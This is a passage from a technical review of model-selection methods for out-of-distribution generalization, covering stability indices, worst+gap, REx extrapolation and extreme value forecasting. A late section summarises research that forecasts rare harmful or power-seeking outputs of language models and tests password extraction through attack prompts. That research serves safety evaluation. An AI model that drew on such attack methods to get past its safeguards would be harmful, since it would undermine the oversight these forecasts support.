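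The same example shows why accuracy has to be considered before stability. If X₁ has the same variance in both domains, a model that always predicts zero also has identical moves and an index of minus infinity.

### Three ways to get the wrong value

Suppose both training domains have $s = 2$. ERM again gives weights of 2/3 and 1/3, so the model and its error in each domain, $(4+s)/9$, are the same as before. But its index is now minus infinity, because the two training domains are identical. A low index can therefore result from either an invariant model or training domains that are alike.

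Ye and colleagues make the same point about values close to the baseline. The example violates their assumption that features invariant across the observed domains are also invariant in the target domains. They leave it to future work to develop an index for features that vary only in unseen domains.

An invariant model can also have a high index. In the regression from the IRM paper, described at the start, the noise in X₂ is constant, while the noise in Y has a variance of 10 in one domain and 20 in the other. With the Hessian of the ordinary average loss, the index is about −1.6 for the invariant model, which uses only X₁, and about −7.2 for ERM, which puts 15/16 of its weight on X₂. An evaluator needs the opposite order. The invariant model has the higher index because X₂ would help it more where Y is noisier, so the two domains would move its weights by different amounts.

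The result would be different if the feature extractor had removed X₂, because the top layer could not then move towards it. So the index depends on features that the model retains but does not use. The noise in Y was the same in every domain of the first regression, and a quarter of the labels are wrong in every domain of Colored MNIST. Across hospitals whose labels differ in quality, the noise would not be the same.

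A third problem affects models trained with a penalty, because $H$ then includes the penalty. A strong penalty makes $H$ large, which shrinks the moves whether or not the model is invariant. The earlier training domains with $s = 1$ and $s = 3$ show this if X₁ has a variance of 2 in the first and 1 in the second. The practical IRM penalty is zero for the invariant model, but also for weights of about 0.89 on X₁ and 0.17 on X₂, which have an average error of 0.75, compared with 1 for the invariant model. As the penalty grows without limit, the IRM solution approaches these other weights, and the index falls to minus infinity even though the model still uses X₂.

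Ye and colleagues overlook this case in their proof because they rely on Arjovsky and colleagues' result that IRM finds the invariant weights.

### What the artificial experiments measured

In a larger regression with five training domains, Ye and colleagues fitted 500 models with each of three methods. The average index was 15.8 for ERM, 5.3 for IRM and 1.3 for REx. The squared weight on the spurious inputs fell in the same order, from 0.58 to 0.11 to 0.03.

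They then tested whether the index reflects how much domains differ, using five Colored MNIST domains with agreement rates centred on 0.80 and spaced $x$ apart. They trained one network with ERM for each of 501 values of $x$ from 0 to 0.1. The correlation between $x$ and the index was 0.987.

This is good evidence that the index measures differences between domains, but no evidence that it measures model quality. The five rates average 0.80 whatever the spacing, so the pooled training data have the same distribution in all 501 runs. ERM should therefore rely on colour to the same extent each time, with equally poor OOD accuracy, even though the index changes. At $x = 0$, where all five domains are alike, the index should match the shuffled baseline, although colour is still a better predictor than the digit in the training data.

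The next experiment did compare models of different quality. Ye and colleagues trained networks with IRM and REx at penalty strengths from 0 to 1,000, with 400 networks per strength. They used two sets of training domains, one with rates of 1.0 and 0.9 and the other with five rates from 0.9 to 0.7. All the networks came within ten points of the best possible test accuracy. A lower index went with higher OOD accuracy, with correlations of about −0.97 and −0.98 for REx and −0.84 and −0.95 for IRM. The index therefore has an advantage over test accuracy, which favoured the weakest penalty in a similar experiment earlier.

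But these correlations pool networks with different penalties. A stronger penalty raised OOD accuracy in this experiment, and it can also lower the index directly through the Hessian. The penalty strength alone might have ranked the networks about as well as the index did. A stricter test would compare networks trained with the same penalty, or score all of them with the Hessian of the ordinary loss.

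The Hessian also caused numerical problems. At high IRM penalties, some of its eigenvalues were close to zero, which made its inverse very large and the index unstable. Ye and colleagues report that this happens rarely and that repeating the experiment once or twice solves it.

They also tried another measure of stability, the conditional mutual information between domain and label given the model's prediction, which is how much more one could learn about the label by knowing the domain. On Colored MNIST, where the exact value is easy to compute, its correlation with OOD accuracy was about −0.99 for both REx and IRM. With the kind of estimator that harder problems would require, the correlations weakened to −0.08 and −0.12.

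### The index on photographs

VLCS combines four collections of photographs: VOC2007, LabelMe, Caltech101 and SUN09. Ye and colleagues treated these four as the only target domains, which let them compute the OOD accuracy. They trained on all but SUN09 and scored each model on held-out images from the three training domains. Their four methods were ERM, group DRO, IRM and Mixup, which trains on blends of images from different domains. The table gives averages over 12 runs per method.

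| Method | Lowest accuracy in an observed domain | OOD accuracy | Overstatement | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 74.4% | 63.9% | 10.5 points | 2.58 |
| ERM | 73.6% | 62.8% | 10.9 points | 1.85 |
| Group DRO | 71.0% | 60.2% | 10.8 points | 5.09 |
| IRM | 41.2% | 31.3% | 9.8 points | 7.62 |

Following their procedure, they first rejected IRM for its low accuracy, which they attributed to unsuitable default settings. The index was close to the shuffled baseline for ERM and Mixup and clearly higher for group DRO. They predicted that group DRO would have the lower OOD accuracy, and it did.

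The prediction was correct but unnecessary, because the lowest observed accuracy already ranks all four methods in the right order. Its value is wrong by about ten points for every method, and the index doesn't correct that. The ranking is still right because the errors are nearly equal.

In a second setting, Caltech101 was the missing domain, and all three accurate methods had an index close to the baseline. ERM's lowest observed accuracy was 73.4%, less than one point above its OOD accuracy of 72.5%. ERM therefore passed the stability check in both settings, although its lowest observed accuracy was nearly 11 points too high in the first. Ye and colleagues recommend collecting more domains to get above 70% in the first setting, but they do so after seeing the OOD accuracy.

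The raw index ranks ERM first in all four settings, followed by Mixup, group DRO and IRM. OOD accuracy gives the same order only when VOC2007 is left out. In the other three settings, Mixup has higher OOD accuracy than ERM. Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and Ye and colleagues advise against comparing raw values across methods. On VLCS, the index reliably identifies only the failed IRM models, which accuracy also identifies.

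### How much can variation grow?

The later framework paper replaces the assumption of perfect invariance with a weaker one. Ye and colleagues suppose that a feature that varies little across the observed domains also varies little across the targets, and they define a limit on how much the variation can grow. For a feature $\phi$ and a set of domains $\mathcal{E}$, the variation is

$$V(\phi,\mathcal{E}) = \max_{y}\ \sup_{e,e'\in\mathcal{E}} \rho\big(P(\phi^e \mid y),\,P(\phi^{e'}\mid y)\big),$$

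where $\rho$ is a distance between distributions, such as total variation. In words: fix a label, compare the feature's distribution in every pair of domains, and take the largest distance over all pairs and labels.

Informativeness measures how well the feature separates the labels. It is the distance between the feature's distributions for two labels, measured in the domain where they are closest and averaged over all pairs of labels. With observed agreement rates of 0.80 and 0.90, colour has a variation of 0.10 and an informativeness of 0.60. A perfectly recognised digit has a variation of 0, but label noise limits its informativeness to 0.50. Colour is therefore more informative than the digit on the observed domains, and its only disadvantage is its higher variation.

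An expansion function $g$ converts variation on the observed domains into a ceiling for variation on the targets:

$$V(\phi,\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}) \le g\big(V(\phi,\mathcal{E}_{\text{obs}})\big).$$

The function must increase, never fall below its input, and approach zero as its input does. Ye and colleagues call a problem learnable if one such function works for every feature whose informativeness is at least a threshold $\delta$. In the colour example, $g$ multiplies the variation by ten.

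The threshold excludes features that happen to be stable on the observed domains but carry no information about the label. There is no reason to expect them to stay stable on other domains.

From these definitions Ye and colleagues derive a bound on the amount by which a model's worst observed performance overstates its worst performance over all targets. If the loss function satisfies a technical condition and the top layer is linear, then

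$$\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} \ell_e(f) - \max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{obs}}} \ell_e(f) \;\le\; C\, g\big(V^{\sup}\big),$$

where $V^{\sup}$ is the largest variation of any normalised weighted combination of the model's features, and $C$ depends on the number of features and the range of the loss. They also construct problems where the gap is at least a constant multiple of $g(V^{\sup})$ for the classifier with the lowest worst observed loss. Up to constants, then, the bound has the right form.

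Its practical use is limited because computing $g$ requires data from the target domains. The bound is also much weaker when the top layer need not be linear. It then raises $g(V^{\sup})$ to the power $\alpha^2/(\alpha+d)^2$, where $d$ is the number of features and $\alpha$ describes how quickly their distributions thin out. With $d = 2{,}048$, as in the networks used in the paper, and $\alpha = 10$, the exponent is about 0.00002, so the bound hardly changes even if the variation becomes tiny. For very well-behaved distributions, $\alpha$ can be much larger than $d$, which brings the exponent close to 1.

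Ye and colleagues looked for an expansion function on Office-Home, a dataset of pictures of everyday objects in four styles. They trained thousands of networks, extracted about two million features, and plotted how much each feature varied across the observed domains against how much it varied across all four. When they set no threshold for informativeness, some features barely varied across the observed domains but varied a lot across the full set, so no expansion function could fit. An expansion function could fit when the threshold was 0.15 or higher.

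Two details weaken this result. First, one can always draw a suitable curve above a finite number of features, as long as none has an observed variation of exactly zero, so the plot shows only how steep the curve has to be. Second, the theorem needs an expansion function that covers the *least* informative combination of a model's features. Among 2,048 features, some combination will probably be almost uninformative about the label, and the Office-Home plot had no expansion function at that level of informativeness.

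### Accuracy minus variation

The theory suggests a rule for selecting models: choose the one with the highest value of

$$\text{Acc}_f - r_0 V_f .$$

$\text{Acc}_f$ is the accuracy on held-out images from the observed domains, and $V_f$ is the average variation of the model's features. The factor $r_0$ sets how much variation counts against accuracy. It should depend on the expansion function, which is unknown, so Ye and colleagues estimate it from the candidate models. They take the models within ten points of the best validation accuracy and divide the standard deviation of these models' accuracies by that of their variations.

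They tested the rule on three benchmarks with four domains each. For each missing domain, they trained 200 networks with five methods, then selected one by validation accuracy and one by the new rule. "OOD accuracy" here is the accuracy on the missing domain, not the minimum over all four. The last column gives the lowest of the four scores, first with selection by validation accuracy and then with the new rule.

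| Benchmark | Mean, selected by accuracy | Mean, selected by the rule | Lowest of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 84.9% | 86.6% | 77.9% → 79.0% |
| Office-Home | 67.1% | 68.1% | 55.6% → 55.1% |
| VLCS | 75.7% | 76.3% | 64.8% → 67.0% |

The rule chose a better model in nine of the 12 cases, an equally good one in two and a worse one in the remaining case. This is encouraging, but the cases on each benchmark share training domains, and the results have no error bars. The worse choice was on Office-Home's hardest domain, so on that benchmark mean accuracy rose while worst-domain accuracy fell.

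In the colour example, the estimate of $r_0$ leaves the rule unable to choose between the digit classifier and the colour classifier. The mixed classifiers described earlier use the digit on a share $q$ of images. With observed rates of 0.80 and 0.90, their mean accuracy is $0.85 - 0.10q$ and the variation of their predictions is $0.10 - 0.10q$. These two quantities have the same standard deviation across candidates, so $r_0$ is 1 and every classifier gets a score of 0.75.

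Any $r_0$ above 1 would select the digit classifier. But this estimate produces a tie whenever accuracy and variation rise together along an exact line. Real candidates scatter around such a line, so the rule favours those with unusually little variation for their accuracy.

The rule also averages over single features, whereas the theorem requires the worst combination. Two features can each be perfectly stable while their combination is not. Suppose that, for a given label, each of two features is +1 or −1 with equal probability. In one domain they always agree and in another they always differ. Neither feature's own distribution changes, but their sum is ±2 in one domain and always 0 in the other. Ye and colleagues warn of this problem and report that the average works well enough in practice. (Their own example doesn't quite fit their definition, because one of its features does change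 once the label is fixed.)

### Does the trade-off carry over to other data?

Other researchers have tested related rules, with mixed results. Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization*, add a measure of the distance between the domains' features to the validation loss and choose the model with the lowest total. They set the distance term's weight to 0.2 by hand. Their rule selected a better model for seven of 12 training methods on PACS and eight of 12 on VLCS. Average accuracy over the 12 methods still fell on PACS, from 84.4% to 84.0%, but rose by half a point on VLCS.

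On Colored MNIST, with an agreement rate of 0.1 in the test domain, their rule was better for nine of the 12 methods. But the selected models were only 10% to 16% accurate, where random guessing would score 50%. The number of wins doesn't show that none of these models would be useful in that domain.

A study of ERM suggests why a fixed weight is hard to find. In *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021) trained about 12,000 networks on rotated digits, VLCS and PACS. Validation error on the source domains predicted the ranking of errors on new domains fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.71. They then combined it with each of 11 other measures, including distances between domains and the sensitivity of the network's outputs. With one formula for all the datasets, only three improved the prediction, and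 one of the distance measures lowered the correlation to 0.56.

When Vedantam and colleagues fitted a separate formula for each dataset and choice of source domains, the same distance measure raised the correlation to 0.83. The measure was therefore informative, but the right weight for it differed from case to case, and fitting that weight required labels from the target domain. Many of their measures also used unlabelled target images, which Ye and colleagues' rules do not use.

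Greater stability across domains can also come with lower accuracy. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that differences between domains kept shrinking as the penalty on them increased, but accuracy on the target domain peaked at a penalty of 0.01. At a penalty of 10, the differences had almost vanished and accuracy collapsed, because training had removed useful information along with the variation.

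Accuracy alone can also be enough under some conditions. *ZooD* (2022) argues that, for linear models, validation across domains selects the invariant features if the spurious correlations vary independently and at random between domains. This fits the earlier calculation that three random draws from the full range of agreement rates would seldom favour colour. A separate stability measure is most useful when the observed domains are more like each other than like the targets, but still differ enough to detect the variation.

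The simplest form of the idea uses only the accuracies. Zaveri kept the 16 of 64 training settings with the best pooled validation accuracy, then chose the one with the highest mean accuracy minus standard deviation across held-out source domains. Zaveri fixed this rule before testing it on 14 new target domains, a safeguard that the other selection studies lack. Its average gain over ordinary validation was 0.1 percentage points (95% interval −0.7 to 1.0). It gained 2.7 points on one wildlife camera location and lost 4.3 on one car model in a set of vehicle-interior images. The study tests stable accuracy rather than stable features, since a model's accuracy can stay level across domains while the features it relies on change.

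## Can the unseen worst be extrapolated from the observed scores?

If a classifier's error ranges from 0.10 to 0.20 across the observed domains, its error in some untested domain may well be higher than 0.20. Hwang and colleagues propose a formula for how much higher. Like the stability rules, it uses both accuracy and variation, but it needs only one error value per domain and no access to the network's features or gradients.

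Their measure, worst+gap, starts from leave-one-domain-out evaluation. Let $e_{\max}$ and $e_{\min}$ be the largest and smallest of the $N$ errors. The measure is

$$e_{\max} + \frac{e_{\max} - e_{\min}}{N-2}.$$

For errors of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.30, the gap between the largest and smallest is 0.20. Adding half of that gap to the largest error gives 0.40. The evaluator computes this number for each training method and picks the method with the lowest. With three domains the whole gap is added, and with two the formula is undefined.

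Hwang and colleagues include both the worst error and the gap because the worst error alone can favour colour over digits, as shown earlier, and the gap alone would favour random guessing, which is equally bad in every domain.

### The standard estimate for a uniform distribution

Statisticians have a standard way to estimate the upper end of a range from a sample of uniform draws. The largest draw is too low an estimate, because the extremes of a sample lie inside the true range (University of Washington handout on the uniform distribution). $N$ draws divide the range into $N+1$ intervals of equal expected length, and $N-1$ of these lie between the smallest and largest draws. The natural estimate for the interval beyond the largest draw is therefore the distance between the smallest and largest draws divided by $N-1$, which is added to the largest draw to correct it.

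For the same four errors, the standard estimate is 0.30 + 0.20/3, or about 0.37. It is right on average if the errors are uniformly distributed. Dividing by $N-2$ instead makes the estimate too high on average, by a tenth of the distribution's full range when $N$ is 4.

Worst+gap is not an upper bound, though some excess might be welcome as a safety margin. For uniform draws, the chance that the true end lies above $e_{\max}$ plus $c$ times the gap is $(1+c)^{-(N-1)}$. With four domains, the true worst error exceeds worst+gap 30% of the time and the standard estimate 42% of the time. A limit that holds 95% of the time has to add 1.71 times the gap, which gives 0.64 in the example. Even under a convenient assumption about the distribution, four domains leave a wide interval, from 0.30 to 0.64.

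### A theorem that assumes uniform errors

Hwang and colleagues support their measure with two theorems. One assumes that a fixed model's errors in different domains are independent draws from a uniform distribution between $a$ and $b$. It concludes that, with probability at least $1-\delta^2$, the largest error over all target domains is

$$\frac{N+1}{N}\,e_{\max} + O\!\left(\frac{b-a}{N\delta}\right),$$

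where the second term is a remainder no larger than some constant times the expression in brackets.

This can't be right, because it fails for a model with an error of 0.25 in every domain. With four domains, the formula gives 5/4 × 0.25, or 0.31, but the true worst error is 0.25. The remainder can't account for the difference, because $b-a$ is zero. If the errors varied slightly, say between 0.249 and 0.251, the formula would still be about six points too high and the remainder would be tiny.

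The largest of $N$ uniform draws from $[a,b]$ has an expected value of $(a+Nb)/(N+1)$, so solving for $b$ leaves a term $-a/N$. The proof mistakenly moves this term into the remainder, which is valid only if $a$ is not large compared with $b-a$. The factor $(N+1)/N$ suits a model whose lowest possible error is zero. It is least suitable for an invariant model on noisy labels, because the model's error is high and hardly varies across domains.

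Even a corrected version would give little reason to add the gap as worst+gap does. The theorem multiplies every model's worst error by the same factor, which leaves the ranking by worst error unchanged. The gap enters only through the remainder, which can be positive or negative. The standard estimate better justifies a gap term, since it follows from the same uniform assumption without the faulty step.

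### A theorem that assumes the answer

The other theorem gives the divisor $N-2$ directly. It assumes that the largest observed error is within $(b-a)/N$ of the true maximum, $b$, and that the smallest is within $(b-a)/N$ of the true minimum, $a$. The gap between these two observed errors then covers at least $(N-2)/N$ of the full range, so the full range is at most $N/(N-2)$ times the gap. The unseen part at the top is at most $1/N$ of the full range, and therefore at most the gap divided by $N-2$.

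The algebra is correct, but it assumes that the gap between the worst observed error and the true worst is at most a small, known fraction of the range of errors. An evaluator who already knew that would have little left to estimate. In the colour example, errors range from 0 to 1 over the target domains. With three observed domains, the assumption requires a worst observed error of at least 0.67, but the colour classifier's is 0.20.

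Random sampling doesn't guarantee the assumption either. With four uniform draws, the lowest falls in the bottom quarter of the range and the highest in the top quarter only 43% of the time. The theorem also doesn't cover how the observed domains were chosen, so it gives no reason to expect the assumption to hold for four image styles that a benchmark's makers picked.

Both theorems concern one fixed model, but the leave-one-domain-out errors come from $N$ different models. Hwang and colleagues substitute these models into the inequality, even though the largest and smallest errors then come from different models. They also assume that training on one more domain never raises the worst error over the target domains.

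In the TCRI paper's Colored MNIST results, ERM's leave-one-domain-out errors were 28.2%, 27.2% and 90.0%, although a final model trained on all three domains would probably have an error near 25% in each. With the substitution, Worst+gap is 90.0% plus the whole gap of 62.8 points, or 152.8%, which is impossible because an error can't exceed 100%.

### Tests with known target domains

The measure might rank methods well even if its derivation is weak. To test this, Hwang and colleagues built five datasets on which the true worst error is known.

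- SR-CMNIST extends Colored MNIST to 101 target domains, with agreement rates of 0, 0.01 and so on up to 1. The observed domains form a majority group, with rates between 0.8 and 0.9, and a minority group, with rates between 0.1 and 0.2. The ratio of the groups is 3:1, 4:1 or 5:1, and the total runs from four domains to 24.
- C-Cats&Dogs uses photographs of cats and dogs in which colour is the spurious feature. It also has 101 target domains, and five observed ones.
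- L-CIFAR10 has ten classes of small photographs, each with a coloured line as the spurious feature, and the same numbers of domains.
- PACS-corrupted and VLCS-corrupted apply 15 kinds of image corruption to the four domains of PACS and of VLCS. Together with the clean images, this makes 64 target domains, from which the researchers drew four or eight as observed domains.

They trained 14 DomainBed algorithms on each dataset with default settings. They compared each measure's ranking of the algorithms with the ranking by true worst error, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. The table shows averages of the published correlations over settings and runs.

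| Dataset | Worst+gap | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| SR-CMNIST | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| C-Cats&Dogs | 0.46 | −0.27 |
| L-CIFAR10 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| PACS-corrupted | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| VLCS-corrupted | 0.67 | 0.59 |

Worst+gap beat the mean on every dataset. Its advantage was large where the researchers had planted a spurious feature and small on the corrupted photographs, but it had the higher correlation in all 12 comparisons behind the last two rows.

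On PACS-corrupted, leaving all versions of one of the four styles out of the observed domains lowered the average correlation from 0.74 to 0.48 for worst+gap and from 0.69 to 0.37 for the mean. Some of the drop may be because there were fewer observed domains, three or six instead of four or eight.

Worst+gap also picked better algorithms. In 36 runs on SR-CMNIST, it selected the truly best algorithm 25 times and the mean did so nine times. When worst+gap was wrong there, its choice was usually almost as good, whereas the mean's choice could have a worst error about 70 points above the best available. The average loss on C-Cats&Dogs was 10.1 points for worst+gap and 39.3 for the mean. On L-CIFAR10, it was 2.1 points for worst+gap and 3.0 for the mean.

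The count of 25 is less impressive than it sounds, because only group DRO and REx were ever the best of the 14 algorithms. Group DRO was best in 28 of the 36 runs, so an evaluator who always chose it would have been right more often without computing any measure.

### Does the gap add anything to the worst error?

The comparison with the mean doesn't show whether the gap helps, because the worst error alone might also have beaten the mean. Hwang and colleagues tested this on three of the datasets. The figures are again correlations with the ranking by true worst error.

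| Dataset | Worst+gap | Worst error only | Gap only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR-CMNIST | 0.720 | 0.749 | 0.694 |
| C-Cats&Dogs | 0.641 | 0.556 | 0.662 |
| L-CIFAR10 | 0.632 | 0.454 | 0.460 |
| Average | 0.664 | 0.586 | 0.605 |

The combination has the highest average and is the only one of the three that never comes last. But it ranks first only on L-CIFAR10, which accounts for most of its lead over the worst error. The comparison also appears incomplete. For C-Cats&Dogs and L-CIFAR10, the worst+gap figures are identical to those published for the 4:1 ratio, one of three ratios the researchers tried. They report no worst-only figures for the corrupted photographs.

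The worst error does best on SR-CMNIST because every setting includes at least one observed domain where colour usually points to the wrong label. An algorithm that learns colour from the other domains fails there, so its worst error shows the failure without any extrapolation. Group DRO succeeds because it can put most of its training weight on that domain.

The 5:0 ratios of C-Cats&Dogs and L-CIFAR10 provide a harder test because they have no minority group, so every observed domain is on one side. The correlation for worst+gap was 0.81 on L-CIFAR10 but only 0.25 on C-Cats&Dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.40 over three runs. The experiments therefore do not establish whether worst+gap works in the situation that produces ranking reversals.

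### More domains can make the choice worse

The answer is clearer for the colour example, where it can be calculated. Suppose the colour classifier's observed errors are spread evenly from 0.10 to 0.20. Its worst error is then 0.20 and its gap is 0.10, however many domains there are. The digit classifier has an error of 0.25 in every domain, so its gap is zero and its score is always 0.25.

| Observed domains | Worst+gap for colour | Standard uniform estimate for colour | Choice by worst+gap |
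|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | digits |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.23 | tie |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.23 | colour |
| 12 | 0.21 | 0.21 | colour |

Worst+gap picks the right classifier with three domains but the wrong one with five. Even with three, its value for colour is 70 points below the true worst error of 1. An evaluator who collected data from more domains in the same narrow range would therefore switch from the right classifier to the wrong one, and would have every reason to feel more confident.

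This happens because, in the formula, each added domain counts as evidence that the observed errors already span nearly the whole range. That is sensible when the domains are drawn at random from all the target domains. Here the estimate converges on 0.20, but this figure, like the result of the $1/(m+1)$ rule, applies only to the range the domains came from.

The gap can also lead to a bad choice when no spurious correlation is involved. Suppose a tumour detector has errors of 0.05 at three hospitals and 0.30 at a fourth, where many labels are wrong. Its worst+gap is 0.30 + 0.25/2, or about 0.43. A second detector with an error of 0.35 at all four hospitals scores 0.35, so worst+gap prefers it even though it is worse at every hospital. Selection by worst or mean error would never prefer a detector that is worse everywhere.

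But the colour example requires this kind of preference, since the digit classifier has the larger error in every observed domain and is still the safer choice. Any rule that can reject the colour classifier must sometimes prefer a model that does worse in every observed domain. That preference will be wrong when the variation comes from label quality instead of a spurious feature, and the errors alone don't show which of the two is the cause.

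Some researchers report the variation separately and let readers decide how much weight to give it. *DGSAM* (2025), which introduces a training method, reports the variance of accuracy across domains alongside the average, arguing that a few test domains similar to the training data can raise the average. It cites a competing method that beat ERM on average but gained little or nothing in two domains where ERM did particularly badly.

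### Weights below zero

Worst+gap is a weighted sum of two errors in which the best domain has a negative weight. Rearranging the formula gives

$$\frac{N-1}{N-2}\,e_{\max} - \frac{1}{N-2}\,e_{\min},$$

and the two weights add up to one. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, the paper that introduced REx, builds a training method on the same device. Ordinary mixtures of domains have weights between 0 and 1. If some weights may be negative while the sum stays at one, the combination can represent a domain beyond the observed ones.

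In Colored MNIST this extrapolation is exact. The colour classifier has errors of 0.1 and 0.2 in domains with agreement rates of 0.9 and 0.8. Give the first a weight of −8 and the second a weight of 9:

$$-8 \times 0.1 + 9 \times 0.2 = 1.0, \qquad -8 \times 0.9 + 9 \times 0.8 = 0.$$

The combination recovers the colour classifier's error of 1 at an agreement rate of 0. The digit classifier has an error of 0.25 in both domains, so any weights that sum to one give 0.25, which is also correct. No other method considered so far recovers the true worst error from these two mild domains.

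It is difficult to know how far to extrapolate, because the right weights depend on knowing the range of target rates in advance. The weights −8 and 9 are right only if the rates extend to 0. If they stop at 0.70, the right weights are −1 and 2, and the colour classifier's worst error is 0.30.

Ranking the classifiers correctly takes much less extrapolation than estimating their worst accuracy correctly. Weights of −0.5 and 1.5 correspond to a rate of 0.75, where the colour and digit classifiers are equally accurate. Any further extrapolation selects the digit classifier, but getting the correct accuracy for the colour classifier at a rate of 0 takes a negative weight 16 times as large.

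Large weights also magnify noise. With 1,000 test images per domain, each of the two measured errors has a standard error of about one percentage point. Weighting them by −8 and 9 gives the extrapolated error a standard error of about 14 points.

In its minimax form, REx doesn't fix the weights but sets a lower limit for them, $\lambda_{\min}$, and takes the combination with the largest error. For $N$ domains with errors $R_e$, this equals

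$$(1 - N\lambda_{\min})\max_e R_e + \lambda_{\min}\sum_e R_e .$$

With $\lambda_{\min} = 0$, the expression is the largest observed error, which group DRO minimises. As $\lambda_{\min}$ becomes more negative, the expression gives more weight to the differences between domains.

This expression rises as domains are added, whereas worst+gap falls. With colour errors spread evenly from 0.10 to 0.20 and a weight limit of −0.5, it gives 0.25 for two domains, 0.33 for five and 0.50 for 12, because each additional domain can receive its own negative weight. The observed errors span the same range throughout, so both changes come from the formulas, not from anything learned about domains outside that range.

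A combination with negative weights may not describe any possible domain. The arithmetic works because error is linear in the probabilities of the different inputs and labels, but negative weights can make some of those probabilities negative. In the colour example, weights of −9 and 10 would give an agreement rate of −0.1 and an error of 1.1. The extrapolation also only continues the variation between the observed domains. If two hospitals differ only in how often they use an old scanner, no weights on their errors will represent a third hospital with a new staining method.

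Extrapolation made a large difference when used for training on Colored MNIST. Minimax REx reached 66.1% accuracy in the test domain, where colour usually indicates the wrong label, compared with 22.3% for the version without negative weights. Krueger and colleagues note that some of the published test accuracies depended on tuning with the test domain. When they selected models by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains, the simpler variance form of REx performed about as well as ERM on four DomainBed datasets. It scored 52.1% against ERM's 52.0% on Colored MNIST and 66.7% against 67.5% on Office-Home.

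Unequal label noise distorts REx in the same way as it distorts worst+gap. If the error is 0.05 at a hospital with clean labels and 0.30 at one with noisy labels, weights of −8 and 9 give an extrapolated error of 2.3, although an error rate can't exceed 1. In linear tasks that Krueger and colleagues took from the IRM paper, REx did poorly when label noise varied between domains, while IRM succeeded.

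### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, offers a way to extrapolate without assuming a uniform distribution. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) applies it to language models, with queries taking the place of domains. A developer may test a model on a thousand queries before it receives billions. Each query has a probability $p$ that a random response to it shows some unwanted behaviour, and the goal is to forecast the highest $p$ among $n$ future queries from a much smaller test set.

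1. Estimate $p$ for each test query and convert it to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which spreads out the very small probabilities.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate the share $S$ of all queries that score higher.
3. Fit a straight line, $\log S = a\psi + b$.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds, which is $-(\log n + b)/a$, and convert this back to a probability.

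The straight line has a theoretical basis, because for a wide class of distributions the logarithm of the share of values above a high threshold falls almost linearly as the threshold rises. The method also has a more modest goal than OOD accuracy, since it forecasts a level that one query in $n$ exceeds, not the maximum over everything that could occur.

Jones and colleagues compared forecasts based on 100 to 1,000 queries with the actual maximum among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For the probability of specific harmful answers, the line's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The line's forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth in 72% of cases. A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance, and the line's was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler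 method.

The forecasts were more accurate for multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, with an average error of 0.05 in the probability itself. When no test query had reached a probability of 0.5, which is when a forecast is most needed, the error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method.

They also used the forecasts to predict which of two query-writing models would produce the query with the highest $p$, given a fixed budget. The forecasts were correct in 63% of settings, compared with 54% for always giving the more common answer. When the two true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were correct 79% of the time. The better model was therefore hard to predict when the probabilities were close, even with hundreds of test queries from each model.

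Measuring $p$ is difficult when the behaviour is rare, and Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one sentence or keyword as a proxy. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, instead estimate the probability of any harmful response. They sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweight the results, which takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the original. They then use extreme value theory to forecast the worst case on unseen queries.

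### When the test set lacks a kind of input

Jones and colleagues assume that test and future queries come from the same distribution, and they leave other cases to later work. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analyse what can go wrong even when this assumption holds. They split the forecast's error into three main parts. Chance variation in the highest test scores adds noise that tends to make the forecast slightly too high with the usual settings. Curvature in the tail can make the forecast too high or too low, because a straight line no longer fits. If a rare, high-risk kind of query is missing from the test set by chance but present in the larger set, the forecast is too low.

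Schwarzer and Niekum took real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast maximum was too low for all 11 models they tried. In one example chosen to show a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the maximum over 2,050 prompts, and the forecast was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

The forecasts got worse when the test and deployment distributions actually differed. In a game where a model has to keep a password secret, the test prompts came only from the mildest type of attack and the deployment prompts came from the other types. The squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. The paper also proves that two distributions can be arbitrarily similar by common measures of distance and still have very different extremes once the number of queries is large enough.

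Schwarzer and Niekum conclude that if scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones, no forecaster can use them to predict the rare scores. They therefore fine-tune the model itself until the line predicts its highest scores. In the password game, this cut the squared error about 60-fold and lowered the highest risk. But the training requires samples of the rare inputs, so it can't help with a kind of domain nobody has observed.

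Most domain benchmarks have only four or five domains, too few to fit a line through the ten highest errors, so the method can't be used on them. Even with plenty of domains, it only extends the tail of the observed errors. Suppose an evaluator observes 100 Colored MNIST domains with rates spread evenly between 0.80 and 0.90, fits the line to the colour classifier's ten largest errors, and extends it to the worst of a million domains. The forecast worst error is about 0.24, below the digit classifier's 0.25, so the evaluator would choose the colour classifier.

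## What can be bounded by assuming how domains differ?

An evaluator who knows that only the colouring can change between Colored MNIST domains can bound accuracy in a new domain without forecasting from the scores. The colour classifier's accuracy can be anything from 0 to 1, while the digit classifier's stays at 0.75.

Statisticians call a quantity *identified* if only one value is consistent with the data and the assumptions, and *partially identified* if a range of values is. Here the digit classifier's accuracy in the new domain is identified, but the colour classifier's is partially identified. More images from the observed domains wouldn't narrow its range.

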